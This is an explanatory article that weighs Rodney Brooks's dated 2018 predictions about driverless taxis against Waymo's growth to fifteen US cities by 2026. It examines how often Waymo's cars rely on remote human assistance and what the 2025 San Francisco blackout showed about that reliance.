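# Rodney Brooks's doubts about self-driving cars, and how they have fared as Waymo expanded

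## What did Brooks predict about self-driving cars, and why?

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the car. The leading American operator is Waymo, which began inside Google in 2009. General Motors ran an early rival, Cruise, and disbanded it in December 2024. Amazon owns another, Zoox, and Tesla has been trying to enter the business.

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines levels of car automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set limits of place and weather, and no human has to take over. Level 5 removes those limits. Companies that are still unsure of their software usually put an employee, called a safety monitor, in one of the front seats to step in if the car makes a mistake. Much of the dispute over robotaxis is about whether a safety monitor is present and, when the front seats are empty, what the company's remote staff are doing.

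Rodney Brooks, one of the most persistent doubters of self-driving cars, builds and sells robots himself. He led the computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, then Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Rodney Brooks*. On 1 January 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) gave dates for his predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95.

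### The table of 2018

Brooks labeled his predictions NET ("no earlier than" the year given), BY ("by" that year), or NIML ("not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050). Five rows of the table concern robotaxis.

| What Brooks said would happen | Date | His comment in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| "First driverless 'taxi' service in a major US city", with dedicated stops and limits on weather and time of day | NET 2021 (NET 2022 in the original post) | The stops would resemble bus stops, marked and reserved |
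| Such services "in 10 major US cities", over a wider area, with people driving the same cars at other times | NET 2025 | Depends on when sensors get cheap enough |
| Such a service "in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities" | NET 2028 | Expansion would begin very slowly, and companies might share stops |
| A service in one major city with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations", even in a restricted area | NET 2032 | Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already do this |
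| Services "operating on all streets" in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Unless those areas ban parking and human drivers first |

The first date was NET 2022 in the original post and in the tables reprinted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) and *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021). *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) lists it as NET 2021 and declares the prediction correct, yet Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he had never altered the text of those columns. The change may be a copying slip, since the row for dedicated freeway lanes also reads NET 2021. It makes the prediction slightly easier to satisfy, but by his own reckoning no service had qualified by the end of 2021, so he would have been correct under either date.

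A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction fails only if the event comes early. If every robotaxi company had gone bankrupt in 2019, all five NET predictions would have held. Brooks accounted for this in his colour scheme. He used green for correct predictions, red for events that came before his date, and pale blue for NET dates that were technically right but had begun to look far too optimistic. He also predicted that a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable district no earlier than 2027 and by 2031, a prediction that can also fail if the ban comes late.

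Brooks stated two conditions outside the wording of the table's rows. In the text around the table, he wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and that the true test would come when owners of driverless taxis were making money. A year later he added a note to the first row, and kept it in the 2020 scorecard, saying that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Anyone scoring the predictions has to decide how far to apply these conditions.

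### Why he expected delay

Brooks lived in Cambridgeport, a neighbourhood of narrow one-way streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when he began writing about driverless cars, and much of his case comes from watching the traffic there. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (June 2017), he worked through what a driver should do when a stopped vehicle blocks a street too narrow for passing, which depends on who has stopped and why. A soft toot will usually get someone who is texting to move, but it is rude when a carer is helping a frail person out of a car. It makes sense to wait behind a delivery truck, which probably won't stop again soon. A garbage truck will stop every few yards, so it is better to follow it to the first side street and turn off. If a plumber's truck is blocking the street, the driver should sound the horn loudly. People who drive there recognise these cases from small clues,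 almost without noticing.

Brooks's best example is a morning when roadworks had closed the one street he could legally turn into. His only lawful choice was to stop, but he drove the wrong way down a one-way street instead. An empty self-driving car would have to decide to break the law too. If it didn't, more empty cars would collect behind it until a police officer arrived to clear the jam with hand signals, which Brooks thought no neural network of the time could interpret. He also raised the problems of tow truck operators, who would need to know that a car wouldn't drive off while they were underneath it, and of no-parking signs, which could be partly handwritten or even fakes put up by residents.

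Brooks's argument is about the number of these problems. Each can be solved, and he never claimed otherwise, but every neighbourhood has its own set, and many need new laws or an agreed standard as well as better software.

Brad Templeton, who writes about robot cars, objected in the comments that this was a very common mistake. He said developers would record each oddity their fleets met, rebuild it in a simulator with a thousand variations, and test every new version of the software against them all. A human in a control centre could handle whatever remained by looking through the car's cameras and deciding what to do. Brooks replied that he saw no disagreement, since he too thought all of it would be solved, but not by 2020, the date many had forecast. He thought it might take thirty years on his own streets. When another reader proposed remote operators, Brooks guessed they would be "part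 of the solution" and described hospital robots that already worked that way, but he still expected "a decade at least until we have even partial penetration". Brooks therefore foresaw in 2017 that remote humans would help these cars, though he did not say that a car with such help would count as driverless.

In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, posted in January 2017, Brooks also pointed to the way pedestrians and drivers in Cambridge negotiate who goes first. Pedestrians step off the kerb expecting the second car, not the first, to stop for them, and they look to the driver for a sign that he has seen them. In Central Square, a busy shopping district nearby, pedestrians who have seen a driver wait patiently will sometimes hold back and wave the car through. Brooks argued that a driverless car would have to understand the wave and had no way to acknowledge it. If it pushed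 on, residents would feel like second-class users of their own street. If it always gave way, it might sit at a crossing for hours with angry drivers behind it, and people could make it stop for fun by pretending to step out.

Brooks thought people would come to feel contempt for the cars and then resist them, which would confine Level 4 vehicles to limited areas even once the technology was reasonable. He also guessed that the public would refuse to accept even ten deaths a year from driverless cars, although human drivers were killing about 35,000 people a year in the United States. He considered this reaction likely, though not rational.

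Brooks's argument about pedestrians was more speculative than his argument about blocked streets, because hardly anyone had yet met an empty self-driving car and nobody knew how pedestrians would treat one. Templeton's *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* responds that many car companies were already experimenting with how their vehicles deal with people. Brooks himself thought the problem would be milder in city districts where people mostly obey the walk signals. He wrote that Level 4 ride-hailing could start in such districts, possibly including parts of San Francisco.

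Brooks's broadest reason was that new technology takes far longer to spread than to demonstrate. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later, a few weeks before Brooks published his table, unoccupied Waymo cars appeared on public roads in Phoenix. In those thirty years, he argued, researchers had worked mostly on the driving and very little on picking people up, setting them down and dealing with passengers who cannot drive. The price of sensors, the regulations and who pays after a crash were also unsettled.

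For comparison, Brooks pointed to IPv6, a newer addressing system for the internet. Engineers defined it in 1996 because the old system was going to run out of addresses, and there were no technical obstacles to adopting it. At the end of 2017, its share still ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks admitted that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected IPv6 to be universal by about 2010. He was still making the argument in August 2026, when he wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than winning the first few dozen satisfied customers.

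One reader of the 2018 post pointed out that mobile phones had gone from the first analogue handsets to the iPhone X in about the time Brooks's forecasts covered. Brooks replied that mobile phones could develop alongside the old network without taking anything away from anyone. Street space is limited, he said, so a city would have to displace something to make room for driverless cars, which would upset many people.

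Brooks's whole table assumed that driverless cars would have special lanes, marked stops and zones closed to human drivers, rather than simply replacing ordinary cars on ordinary streets. That is why a service with fixed stops comes first in his list and a service that picks people up anywhere comes about a decade later. If a company made its cars good enough for streets as they are, there would be no reason for that gap. By January 2022 he had noticed part of the problem. Nobody was building dedicated lanes or self-parking garages, though he still thought both were practical, and he called it hubris to have assumed that others would see things his way. He asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that things nobody was working on would not happen for a while, a question worth asking of NET predictions in general.

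### The forecasts he was answering

Brooks was arguing against specific, public forecasts. For his talks he made a slide of industry leaders' predictions, copied from a website that collected them, as they stood on 27 March 2017. Each line shows when someone made the forecast and when the cars were due. He has reprinted the slide in his scorecards ever since, marking off the dates as they passed. He counted twelve of twenty-one forecasts as lapsed in January 2021, and seventeen of twenty-three a year later. In January 2026 he counted eighteen of twenty as due by the end of 2025. The total varies between editions, but more importantly, none of those eighteen had come true.

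Individual entries support his view. Daimler's chairman said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. Brooks noted that in November 2019 Daimler's new chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check" and said that making such vehicles safe had proved harder than the company had thought. In another entry, Audi promised full autonomy by 2017, the year of the snapshot. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) repeats a third, Elon Musk's 2015 forecast that a fully autonomous Tesla would arrive in 2018 and win approval by 2021.

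The chart shows that the industry's public timetable was badly wrong. It is weaker evidence that Brooks's own dates were right, because anyone who answered "later" to every prediction would have done equally well. The zero may also be partly due to his strict reading of what the executives had promised, which excludes a car that can call on a remote human.

### What he saw from the back seat

Brooks has also ridden in self-driving cars, first in 2012, when a forerunner of Waymo's cars took him onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. Later, while living in San Francisco, he was a customer of Cruise in its early days, when the service shut down at any hint of fog, which is common in the city.

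In 2025 he took about two dozen Waymo rides in the city. His complaints in the January 2026 scorecard are mild. The wait was usually longer than for an Uber, Waymo chose where to pick him up, and the car rarely dropped him at his door or told him beforehand where it would stop instead. The drop-off problem persisted in August 2026, when Brooks described a ride that ended somewhere other than his house after more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support. This is a nuisance for most passengers, but for Brooks it also bears on the NET 2032 row, which is about stopping anywhere.

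Brooks's longest account of an encounter with a Waymo is from early November 2025, when he was outside the car. A large FedEx truck was parked facing uphill in front of his house, on a hill so steep and narrow that two cars can rarely pass. The driver was unloading a nine-foot delivery for Brooks on a pallet that stuck out beyond the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and began to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed away. Within a minute it tried again, and then a third time. He believed the car had not detected the FedEx driver and could have injured him. It then turned partway round, paused at about 45 degrees for a few seconds, and drove off up the hill.

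Brooks inferred from the pause that the car had called for help and that a remote employee had told it which way to point. That is plausible, but he could not see it happen. The car yielded each time a person stood in front of it, but it apparently failed to predict that the truck would leave uphill, which made waiting to pass pointless and turning around the sensible choice. Brooks had described a very similar blocked street, in a different city, in his 2017 post eight years earlier.

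### The prediction for 2036

On 26 March 2025, Brooks made new forecasts for the ten years to 1 January 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he wrote that two companies, Waymo first and Zoox second, would determine whether self-driving cars in the United States "are successful or abandoned". "No one else matters," he added, which excludes Tesla. He also wrote, "The key metric will be human intervention rate as that will determine profitability."

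Brooks chose these companies for a financial reason. Cruise had failed even with General Motors behind it, and he reasoned that if Waymo or Zoox now collapsed or stopped growing, other companies would find it nearly impossible to raise capital for another attempt, however well the technology worked. His metric reflects the original reason for wanting robotaxis, which was to save the driver's pay. Every person the company employs to rescue, advise or clean up after its cars uses up part of that saving, so a fleet that needs help every few miles saves less than one that needs it once a week.

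Unlike the 2018 table, this forecast has no intermediate milestones, and it leaves open whether the two companies will succeed. Brooks also did not name an intervention rate at which the business would become profitable.

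## How do his dates compare with Waymo's expansion?

Waymo carried paying passengers without a driver in three American cities at the end of 2024 and in fifteen by mid-September 2026. Brooks's robotaxi predictions are mostly about when such services would start and how fast they would spread, so this growth is the best test of them so far.

### From three cities to fifteen

| Date | Cities opened to riders | Total |
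|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix | 3 |
| During 2025 | Austin, Atlanta | 5 |
| By 24 February 2026 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 10 |
| By early July 2026 | Nashville | 11 |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 |
| 14 September 2026 | Las Vegas | 15 |

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Waymo had promised five more cities for the year and, given its record of keeping promises, had "a good shot" at reaching ten. Waymo reached ten within eight weeks, and Korosec (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities* that four of the five opened on 24 February. Brooks's list was already incomplete when he published it. Waymo had set out its plans for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa the previous December, according to *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026).

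Published totals differ by a city or two. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, reported 14 cities on 1 September. On the same day Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reported 13 metropolitan areas, listed 14 in a table, and added that the real number was 15 because the table omitted San José. Two weeks later, in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026), Herger put the total at 16. If San Francisco and San José count as one service, as they do in most news reports, the total was 14 on 1 September and 15 after the Las Vegas launch.

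A city "opens" when Waymo starts inviting people from a waiting list. Waymo lets anyone with the app ride only later. In Dallas the wait between the two was more than five months. In San Diego and Tampa it was six weeks, ending on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book through Uber and may get a human driver instead.

Waymo also does not cover the whole of any new city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) mentions that critics often raise this limitation. According to figures Herger took from Bloomberg, Waymo covers about 50 square miles each in Dallas, Houston, San Diego and Tampa, compared with 350 in Phoenix and more than 330 around San Francisco. Fifty square miles is less than a tenth of Houston. By the same figures, at least 3,100 of Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars were in the five cities it already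 served in 2025, which left at most about 700 for the nine cities it had added by 1 September. The number of cities has therefore grown much faster than the service outside the original five.

Waymo aimed to start service in more than 20 cities in 2026, some of them overseas, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). In early October it began driverless testing in downtown Detroit, as Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*. Detroit and Denver both have snowy winters, and Brooks had complained in January that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow.

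### Rides, miles and a poor summer

Waymo's fleet roughly doubled in a year. An estimate Brooks quoted for August 2025 totals 1,836 cars, and Alvarez, citing US safety filings, reported about 4,000 in May 2026.

National ride figures are less certain. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Launches Paid Autonomous Ride Service in Three Cities* (2026) gives more than 500,000 rides a week. Herger guessed about 4 million a month, nearly twice as many, by scaling up from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. His estimate looks too high, because all of California averaged under 1.3 million rides a month in July and August.

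The California numbers are firmer because Waymo has to report them to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services and publishes the data every quarter. Hubbard (2026) found 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This was Waymo's best month in the state, with 50% more rides than in September 2025.

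The months before the September record were worse. On 19 May Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, and it did not start putting them back until the end of July. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that on 4 July, as crowds headed for the fireworks around the Golden Gate Bridge, Waymo's cars caused an hours-long traffic jam across the north side of San Francisco. California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, a dip that Hubbard noted coincided with the freeway pause. Even after rides recovered, the September record was only about 8% above April's weekly peak.

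Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars carried no passenger, and so earned nothing, on 47.9% of their California miles between July and September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or it may have been moving cars to prepare new areas. The freeway pause may also have left cars in the wrong places.

In January 2025, Brooks asked whether Waymo could expand quickly with profitability in sight. If it could not do so within two years, he thought, large-scale use of what he called "watered down autonomy" would be dead for at least a decade or two. Waymo has clearly expanded quickly, but ride counts don't show whether profitability is in sight, and a rising share of empty miles makes it harder to reach.

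Waymo reported in September 2026 that its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. This is the company's own analysis, and it covers more than 270 million miles driven with no company employee in the car, up to June 2026 and only in the five metropolitan areas Waymo served in 2025.

### Two ways to score the table

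Most arguments about Brooks's record are about what counts as a driverless taxi. The strict standard excludes any human help, even from a distance, while the looser one allows remote staff to advise the car as long as nobody from the company sits in it.

| Prediction | No human help at all | Remote assistance allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First service in a major US city, with fixed stops: NET 2021 | Held | Held, unless Phoenix's suburbs count as a major city |
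| Ten major cities: NET 2025 | Held | Held: Waymo reached ten in February 2026 |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities: NET 2028 | Very likely to hold | Likely to hold |
| Any pick-up and drop-off point in one major city: NET 2032 | Holding so far | Failed by about eight years |
| All streets in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village: NET 2035 | Holding so far | Holding so far |
| A city district closed to parking and human drivers: NET 2027, BY 2031 | Early date safe, late date in doubt | The same |

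Brooks's predictions have almost no misses in the strict column, but that is weak evidence that he judged the timing well. Every American company that has run taxis with no one in the front seats has also employed remote helpers. If using remote helpers disqualifies a service, the United States has never had a robotaxi service, and a "no earlier than" prediction about one can't have failed yet.

The looser column is a real test of Brooks's forecasts, and he does well on the ten-city row. Waymo reached ten cities about fourteen months after the earliest date he allowed, long after most of the industry's own forecast dates had passed. Read literally, the row's conditions still haven't been met, because Brooks also required that people drive the same cars at other times. Waymo doesn't offer this, and in January 2025 Brooks called such dual use unlikely before 2050.

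The first row is a closer call than it looks, because Waymo began offering the public driverless rides in Chandler and other Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, earlier than either version of Brooks's date. He didn't count those rides, which seems fair for a prediction about a major city, though a less sympathetic scorer could disagree.

Brooks was too optimistic about the closed district. In his summer 2026 post, he wrote that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had given the idea any thought, and that his later date was "in grave danger".

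### The prediction that failed

Brooks had predicted that a pick-up-anywhere taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" one, eight years ahead of his date. He didn't count his prediction as simply wrong, because there were humans in the loop and regular users knew that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped.

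The second reason is weak. A car that pulls over near almost any address in San Francisco is much closer to the service he dated 2032 than to the one with marked stops that he dated 2021. It doesn't always stop at the door, and being let out half a block from home in the rain is certainly worse service than a good taxi gives.

In the same scorecard, Brooks introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that look just like what he said would take much longer, but where the underlying achievement is not what people expected. He had in mind mainly technology that seems to work alone but gets undisclosed help from people.

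San Francisco fits that description. In the January 2025 and January 2026 tables, Brooks printed the row's date twice in its cell, which he did for no other prediction about cars. This looks like a split verdict rather than a plain red. By the summer of 2026 he was treating the row as closed. He counted six dated predictions about cars still to be decided, between 2031 and 2045, while the table has seven if NET 2032 is included.

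### Fifty cities before 2028

In the same summer post, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct eighteen months early. He wrote that he had originally meant "really driverless", but that because the world had changed, he would now count services with remote human operators, though not those with a safety monitor in either front seat. He said that even by this looser standard, there would not be fifty cities in time.

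Brooks argued that Waymo, which had five cities in 2025 and would double to ten in 2026, would have to grow fivefold, to 50, in 2027. He had not heard the company say it would try.

Brooks's starting figure was out of date. His post refers to a NASA statement of 24 July 2026, and by then Waymo was already in eleven cities, all of which Quartz (2026) had listed two weeks earlier. Reaching 50 cities would take about a 3.6-fold increase from the 14 cities of 1 September, or 3.3-fold from the 15 after Las Vegas. Waymo had just tripled its number of cities in under nine months, so growth of that order is less absurd than a quintupling sounds.

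Waymo would still have to open in 35 more cities between mid-September 2026 and the end of 2027. That is more than two a month, and it averaged a little over one a month in 2026. Counting Zoox would add little, because Waymo already serves both cities where Zoox carried passengers in 2025, Las Vegas and San Francisco. Brooks will probably be right about this prediction, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

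The wording of the row could reduce that room further. Lists of the biggest US cities normally rank municipalities, not metropolitan areas, and one Waymo service area can cover several. San José is listed separately, as are Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, parts of which lie inside Waymo's Phoenix zone. Adding these four to the 14 gives roughly 18. Las Vegas may add nothing, because the zone Herger describes runs up the Strip as far as Sahara Avenue, and that stretch is outside the city limits.

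Waymo would need to grow about 2.8-fold from 18 cities, and it could do some of that without launching anywhere new. In August the CPUC approved its expansion into 18 California counties. They include Orange, Alameda and Sacramento counties, which contain five of the hundred biggest cities: Anaheim, Santa Ana, Irvine, Oakland and Sacramento. If Waymo served all five, it would be in 23, still less than half of what it needs.

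Allowing remote help in this row is a sound way to argue, because a prediction that holds on terms that favour the other side also holds on stricter ones. Brooks had made the same point in January 2025, when he wrote that even the "watered down version" would not reach 50 cities by 2028. But he does not allow remote help in the NET 2032 row, where doing so would make his prediction wrong. The same post gives Waymo's taxis as its first example of hemming and hawing, because people help the cars.

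### The charge of "rules lawyering"

In January 2026, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering". The user, bhelkey, was commenting in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, and argued that the original predictions were clear but Brooks was adding conditions when he marked them. The second example bhelkey gave was a prediction about robots that can find their way around a cluttered home. Brooks had ruled out small four-legged robots partly because they were unsafe around children, but the prediction had never mentioned child safety.

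The same complaint had appeared a year earlier in the Hacker News thread on *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), where a user called sashank_1509 argued that Brooks had set a standard no real service could meet. Even if Waymo announced that its cars needed help only once in a thousand miles, the user argued, Brooks could multiply that rate by the trillions of miles Americans drive each year and still say the cars weren't driving themselves. Another user, mvdtnz, defended Brooks, arguing that a car operated by humans is not self-driving by any sensible definition.

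Brooks answered in his summer 2026 post that the companies did not deliver what they promised. Everyone was saying the cars would drive themselves, he wrote, and he was predicting when that would happen. People may be happy with what they got, but he wants credit for saying that what was promised was far off. He contrasted Waymo with the warehouse robots made by his own company, Robust.AI, which he said have no remote operators and "just work". He noted that anyone nearby can grab one and redirect it. That is also human help, but it requires workers on the spot, and an empty car on a public street has none.

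This is a fair reply to the executives of 2017, but it works less well as a defence of the NET 2032 row. His 2018 comment on that row used Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis as the yardstick, so he was comparing services from the passenger's point of view. In 2024, a passenger in San Francisco could summon a car with nobody in it and ride to an address of their choosing. Sashank_1509 also had a point about the standard for calling a car driverless. Brooks has never said how rare remote help must become to meet it. If remote help must never happen, his prediction could remain correct for decades even if robotaxis became widespread.

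Bhelkey's own evidence was poor, however. It came from California reports from 2024, in which Waymo's test cars drove about 10,000 miles per "disengagement". A user called strange_quark replied that "it's the companies doing the lawyering". A disengagement means the car went back to full manual control, so the figure excludes the times a remote worker only advised it. Bhelkey had not known this, and agreed that a Waymo that needed help every ten or twenty minutes should not be called Level 4.

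## How much do Waymo's cars rely on remote humans, and are they still driverless?

Waymo treats the number of times its cars request human help as a trade secret. Whether the cars count as driverless depends partly on that number and partly on what the helpers do, which Waymo has described in some detail.

### What happens when a car asks for help

Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, explained how the cars get remote help in a letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts on 17 February. A car's software can request help when it encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, even if the car could continue without it. Waymo's system sends the request to an available agent trained for that type of request. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and they don't watch any particular car between requests.

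The agent looks at images from the car's cameras and replies. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean or anyone is still inside. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. A reply takes seconds on average, and the software keeps driving in the meantime. McNamara wrote that the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers.

The software can also delay or refuse a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion.

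This safeguard works only if the software can tell that the advice is bad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the industry's answers to him, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent.

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes, so even a short delay in the connection matters. McNamara wrote that Waymo has never driven its cars this way. The closest it comes is a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can use the tool to prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

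Remote assistance is only part of the work people do to keep Waymo's cars running. A Rider Support team talks to passengers through the car's screen or the app, and a US-based response team deals with crashes, police and towing. Brooks also pointed to Honk, an app through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door a customer left open. Tow truck operators use the same app to find cars with worse problems, and depot workers clean the cars and plug them in. In an ordinary taxi, the driver does most of this work.

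### How often people help

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the companies don't advertise how often remote staff help, but that "it is believed to be every few miles". He didn't say who believed it. The belief most likely comes from Cruise, which by the end of 2023 had admitted that humans were intervening, as Brooks put it, "a few percent of the time". He wrote at the time that, unless Waymo clearly said otherwise, one had to assume the same of its cars.

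Help "a few percent of the time" can easily mean help "every few miles". A car averaging 12 miles an hour in city traffic takes five minutes to cover a mile. If someone helps it for 3% of that time, it gets nine seconds of help per mile, or one 30-second session about every three miles. The speed and session length are assumptions, but under them Brooks's figure is a reasonable reading of what Cruise admitted. The figure is much weaker evidence about Waymo, which had different software and two more years to improve it.

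The best public data on Waymo comes from its reports to the California Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard found that from July to September 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California and made 161,824 stops in which the remote team helped. That is one such stop every 206 miles, or about 4 per 100 rides. If these stops were all the help the cars received, Brooks's figure would be about fifty times too high.

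The 161,824 stops represent only part of the help Waymo's cars get from remote agents. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as one in which a car stops, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays stopped for at least 30 seconds (for fleet totals) or two minutes (for reports on individual incidents). Hubbard doesn't specify which minimum applies to the 161,824 stops, but both exclude shorter stops and requests that agents answer while the car is moving. Waymo's agents typically reply within seconds, so the count probably omits most of their work.

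The count may also include some stops where the car didn't need help, such as when it was waiting behind other traffic. Waymo (2026) told the commission in a January filing that it can't always tell whether the assistance was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop.

California came close to collecting a figure that would show how much Waymo's cars rely on remote humans. When the commission was drafting its rules in 2023, San Francisco's transport agencies suggested that reporting every call for remote assistance could be useful. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that staff had to retrieve in person. The commission chose a definition between the two.

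In February 2026, Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for the figure. His office reported in March that all seven had refused. May Mobility replied that companies measure this differently, so the numbers could mislead. McNamara argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging Waymo's software, because so many resolve themselves, and that publishing it would help competitors. But he wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially over time.

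May Mobility has a point, because a cautious company might program its cars to request help more often. McNamara's first objection is easier to address. Waymo could publish only the requests that an agent answered, or only those that changed what the car did, which Markey had also asked for.

Without such a figure, critics often use disengagements, which leave out remote advice, as bhelkey learned on Hacker News. Disengagements are also a measure for test cars with someone at the wheel. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) definition quoted in TechYes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* covers failures of the technology and moments when the test driver must take "immediate manual control".

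| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Technology failures and takeovers by a test driver | Remote advice |
| Stops with remote assistance | Stops of at least 30 seconds or two minutes that need outside help | Requests that agents answer sooner, or while the car is moving |
| Remote assistance requests | Every question a car sends | Nothing, but the companies keep the number secret |

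The California DMV (2026) requires companies with deployed Level 4 cars to file quarterly reports on "vehicle immobilizations". These will add data on stranded cars, but they probably won't include much about brief requests either.

### What 70 agents can do

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. According to a comment published by Human Progress, this ratio proves that the system handles "the vast majority of driving situations on its own". The comment compares it with the ratio Chinese regulators long required, about one remote operator for every three cars, a rule they have since loosened.

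Waymo has too few remote staff to drive its cars routinely. The cars together covered about 24,000 miles in an average hour, far more than 70 people could drive.

The number of remote agents is much weaker evidence of how often the cars get advice. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drive about 340 miles and complete 34 rides for each hour an agent works. Assuming a request takes 30 seconds, one agent could answer 120 an hour, or one for about every three miles the cars drive. Nobody could keep up that pace for a whole shift, but even at half that pace, the cars would get an answer about every six miles.

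Brooks's "every few miles" is therefore possible, but so is a much lower rate. The cars may also send more requests than the agents could handle, since most requests expire before anyone replies. The staffing does limit the cost of remote labour per ride, because each hour of an agent's pay is spread over 34 rides.

### Advice, control and Level 4

Brooks objects to calling these cars Level 4 because they can contact a remote person in situations they can't handle. "That is not what level 4 promises", he wrote in January 2026. He conceded that remote help isn't the same as a driver putting their hands back on the wheel.

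That concession matters because the SAE's standard, J3016, makes the same distinction. Its 2021 edition defines remote assistance and remote driving in separate sections, both of which McNamara cites. A remote assistant gives a driverless car information or advice that helps it continue its trip, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving. Waymo replied to its critics in a post titled "Advice, not control". McNamara added that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025, visited one of its centres for several days, and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

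News coverage often blurs the distinction. For example, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* uses "teleoperation" for everything from monitoring a car to controlling it, and includes the work of Waymo's agents under that term.

Waymo has the better case on the wording of the standard. An agent who suggests a path has not taken over the driving, and a car that occasionally needs a suggestion can still be Level 4. Brooks has a stronger case about what people expected in 2018. Under the commission's definition, a true stoppage event happens only when the trip would have ended there without help.

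How often that happens should affect what people call the cars, even though the SAE's levels don't depend on it. A car that makes one long stop in 25 rides still seems "driverless" in the ordinary sense. If an agent also makes a real decision every few miles, the word overstates how independently the car drives. The school bus case shows that such a decision can determine whether the car obeys the law, even if the agent never touches the controls.

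### The San Francisco blackout

The best evidence for Brooks's worry comes from 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop at intersections and stay there.

Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's filing, they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars waited at the intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

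Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at unlit traffic lights. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve it.

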